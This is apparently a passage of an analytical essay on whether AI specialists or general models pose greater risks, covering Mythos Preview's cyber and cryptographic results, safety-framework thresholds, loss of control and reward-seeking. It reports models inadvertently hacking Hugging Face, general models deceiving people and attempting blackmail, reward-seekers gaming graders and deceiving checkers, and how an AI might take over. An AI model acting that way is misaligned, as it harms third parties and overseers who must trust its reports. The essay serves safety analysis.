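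Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding software flaws from working out how to exploit them. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

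The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

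Mythos Preview was also good at joining steps together. Two companies that used it, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three out of ten attempts, and that no other model tested had completed it at all. These results come from only one field, but the gain is the kind we would expect from the five-skill example when a system becomes more reliable at every step.

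Mythos is an awkward example of danger without generality, because it is a general-purpose language model. Its hacking ability supports Transformer's point that one strong skill can be dangerous regardless of a system's other abilities. But a model trained only to hack might not be as good at it, because hacking is easier for a system that can also read documentation, write programs and plan, as a general model can.

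### Cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. They also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use.

At least some of cryptography offers the quick, reliable feedback that helped AI beat specialists in mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster. Even a formal proof helps only if an expert confirms that it proves the right statement.

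A more serious result followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so people can't patch them like a programming mistake and have to switch to cryptography based on different mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods.

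This is probably the best evidence so far that expertise in one technical field could threaten a whole society, because banks, hospitals and governments all depend on cryptography. It also shows how hard it is to know in advance which fields are dangerous, since much of cryptography is based on number theory and algebra, and few people would object to training a model in either. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third could too.

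### Thresholds set one field at a time

AI developers try to catch such dangers with safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. Most of these thresholds concern a particular field. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it can fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it can dramatically speed up progress in AI.

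Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model that passed a threshold only with stronger safeguards, and had to check that the model didn't need the next level of protection. OpenAI's framework that year tracked AI's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

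Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It described the new version as a voluntary framework and promised more openness about its decisions. The policy now includes separate recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with rules for outside review (Anthropic, 2026). A risk report could include a danger that spans several fields even if no single threshold covers it.

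Developers usually define the threshold for each field by the harm a model could help cause, so it covers more than skill in that field. A good test for biological weapons measures whether someone could complete the whole project with the model's help, which takes planning and purchasing as well as biology. But a project might also draw on fields that aren't on any list, such as logistics. In the five-skill example, raising each skill from 60% to 80% would look like a moderate improvement in five separate tests, but it would raise the chance of completing the project from 8% to 33%. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI had no separate threshold for a combined improvement of this kind.

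A test of a finished model also doesn't show what it could do after another month of training. Developers have partly allowed for this. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to consider the extra training that a realistic attacker could do, and to repeat the full assessment once six months of improvements in training and related techniques had built up. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that it still did worse than o3, a model below OpenAI's "high" threshold in both fields.

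That is a sensible way to test a general learner, because it measures what someone could turn the model into. But the result holds only for the training that the testers tried. An attacker with better exercises, or with a better training method invented a year later, might get further. The problem is greatest when attackers have a model's weights, because the developer can't stop them from continuing the training. If people can reach the model only through the developer's service, the developer can refuse to train it in a dangerous field.

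### When the specialism is AI research

If the medical company trained its model to be an expert in AI research, that model could train the other specialists. Thresholds for AI research therefore differ from the rest, because once a system can add new fields of expertise by itself, a test showing that it lacks a dangerous skill may be out of date within weeks.

People would also find it harder to check what the system produces. Suppose it trains fifty specialists on 1,000 exercises each. If a person needs ten minutes to check one exercise and its grader, checking all 50,000 would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. The company would be tempted to check only a small sample or let another AI do it. A flaw in how the first system designs graders could then end up in all fifty specialists. If the system had aims of its own, it could in principle pass those on too.

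Loss of control is a different kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. Transformer treats it as an exception to its main point and says that it does depend on AGI. This seems mostly right for the extreme case, because people trying to stop an AI would keep changing their tactics, and a system that needed a month of training for every new tactic would probably lose.

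A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, argued that an AI would have to be close to the best in many different areas to take over the world, and thought this very unlikely because no human is close to the best in all of them. Another participant replied that a general-purpose AI's abilities tend to improve together. Training on demand is another reason to doubt the comparison with humans, because developers could deliberately make one system excellent in all those areas, while a person doesn't have time to master them all. Such a system would have the means to take over, but it would also need a reason to try.

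Smaller losses of control require much less ability than a takeover. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone having asked for an attack. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. A system that is very good at hacking can do damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, even if it could not take over a country.

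### How varied training could encourage reward-seeking

Training in many fields might also affect what a model tries to do. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but a model can score well for different reasons. When the medical company's model designs a good sensor, it may be applying what it has learned about sensors, or it may have worked out what the grader rewards and aimed for that. A model that habitually does the second is called a reward-seeker.

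Researchers have borrowed an equation from the study of evolution to describe how such habits spread. In its simplest form,

ln(odds after *t* batches) = ln(starting odds) + *c* × *g* × *t*

where the odds are those of the habit appearing in an attempt, *c* is a constant for the training method, and *g* is the habit's advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of attempts and *c* × *g* is 0.01. It will appear in about 50% of attempts after 460 batches and 99% after 920. If the habit lowers the reward, *g* is negative and the habit dies out.

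*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested equations of this type on real training. The researchers estimated the constant from one run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The researchers could also predict whether training would make a particular kind of misbehaviour more or less common.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

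For example, suppose the company can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across fields. If it trains the model in two fields, the model gets 5,000 attempts at learning the methods of each. If it trains the model in fifty, the model gets only 200 per field. But asking what the grader will reward helps in every field, so the model can practise that habit in all 10,000 attempts either way. The more fields there are, the greater the habit's advantage over methods that work in only one.

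An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, explored the idea with a mathematical toy model. In its simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough. Reward-seeking also had to bring an advantage on average and carry over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do the same task. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training could simply favour useful general skills.

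Experiments have given mixed results. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right. Neither experiment directly tested the prediction about variety, which would require training similar models on different numbers of fields.

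A reward-seeker isn't necessarily dangerous. If the company's graders are good and the model expects someone to check its work, it may behave well. It becomes dangerous when it can get a higher score by deceiving the people who check. A model with expertise in fifty fields would have more ways to do that than a model that knows only sensors, and fewer people would be able to catch it.

### The case for separate specialists

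If the theory is right, fifty specialist models, each trained in one field, should be less likely to become reward-seekers than one model trained in all fifty. Each specialist could still learn to cheat its own grader, but its training would do less to encourage a general habit of pleasing graders.

Drexler's case for separate services is also partly about safety, since a service can have a limited task, budget and deadline, and people can use differently built systems to check its work. Marcus (2025) makes a simpler version of the argument in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. Researchers have caught general models deceiving people and even attempting blackmail, but AlphaFold and Waymo's self-driving systems won't do that, because their abilities are much narrower.

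In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a different limit, based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable but has little autonomy or generality, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties and get most of the benefits of AI from them. He wants governments to use limits on computing power and stricter legal liability to prevent developers from building systems that are strong in all three.

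Keeping the specialists separate also makes it easier to control access. The company could sell its contract specialist to anyone and restrict its virology specialist to approved laboratories. With a single model, it would have to block dangerous requests, and someone might find a way around the block.

But separate specialists offer less protection against misuse than against loss of control. In the five-skill example, five specialists that are each 90% reliable give a group the same 59% chance of success as one model with all five skills, if someone in the group can pass the work between them. And a specialist in a dangerous field is the kind of model Transformer warns about.

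Users also have strong reasons to join the specialists together. A company that kept people in charge of noticing problems, designing the training and combining the results would have taken about six times as long to fix the detectors' false alarms as a competitor that left all three jobs to AI. Gwern Branwen argued more generally in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will tend to beat systems that only advise people. If a coordinator can decide which new specialists to train and can act without asking anyone, the whole system may have all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart, even though none of the specialists does.

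The safety benefit of separate specialists depends heavily on who or what coordinates them. If people do, they can stop the work between steps, but if an AI does, people may have little more control than they would over a single model.

### The same expertise in defence

A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the hospital fix it. Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as capable as elite human researchers. If other developers stay on Epoch AI's trend, approved users of a model that is seven months ahead have roughly seven months to repair their software before similar abilities become common.

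That may not be enough time. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products or AI models, so they benefit when people worry about such attacks. Still, a water company with old equipment and two IT staff will probably take longer to install fixes than Mozilla does.

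Cryptographers may have been luckier with their timing, because many organisations were already preparing to replace older methods threatened by quantum computers. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, as long as it didn't break all the replacements too. Cryptographers come to trust new methods that survive attacks, so AI could help show which ones are sound by trying to break them. After their December findings, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

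Biology may favour attackers more than software does. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it reaches the public. AI could shorten the design stage and help with the rest, and the medical company's detector would give earlier warning of an outbreak. But the physical work slows defenders as well as attackers, and defenders may have to protect billions of people.
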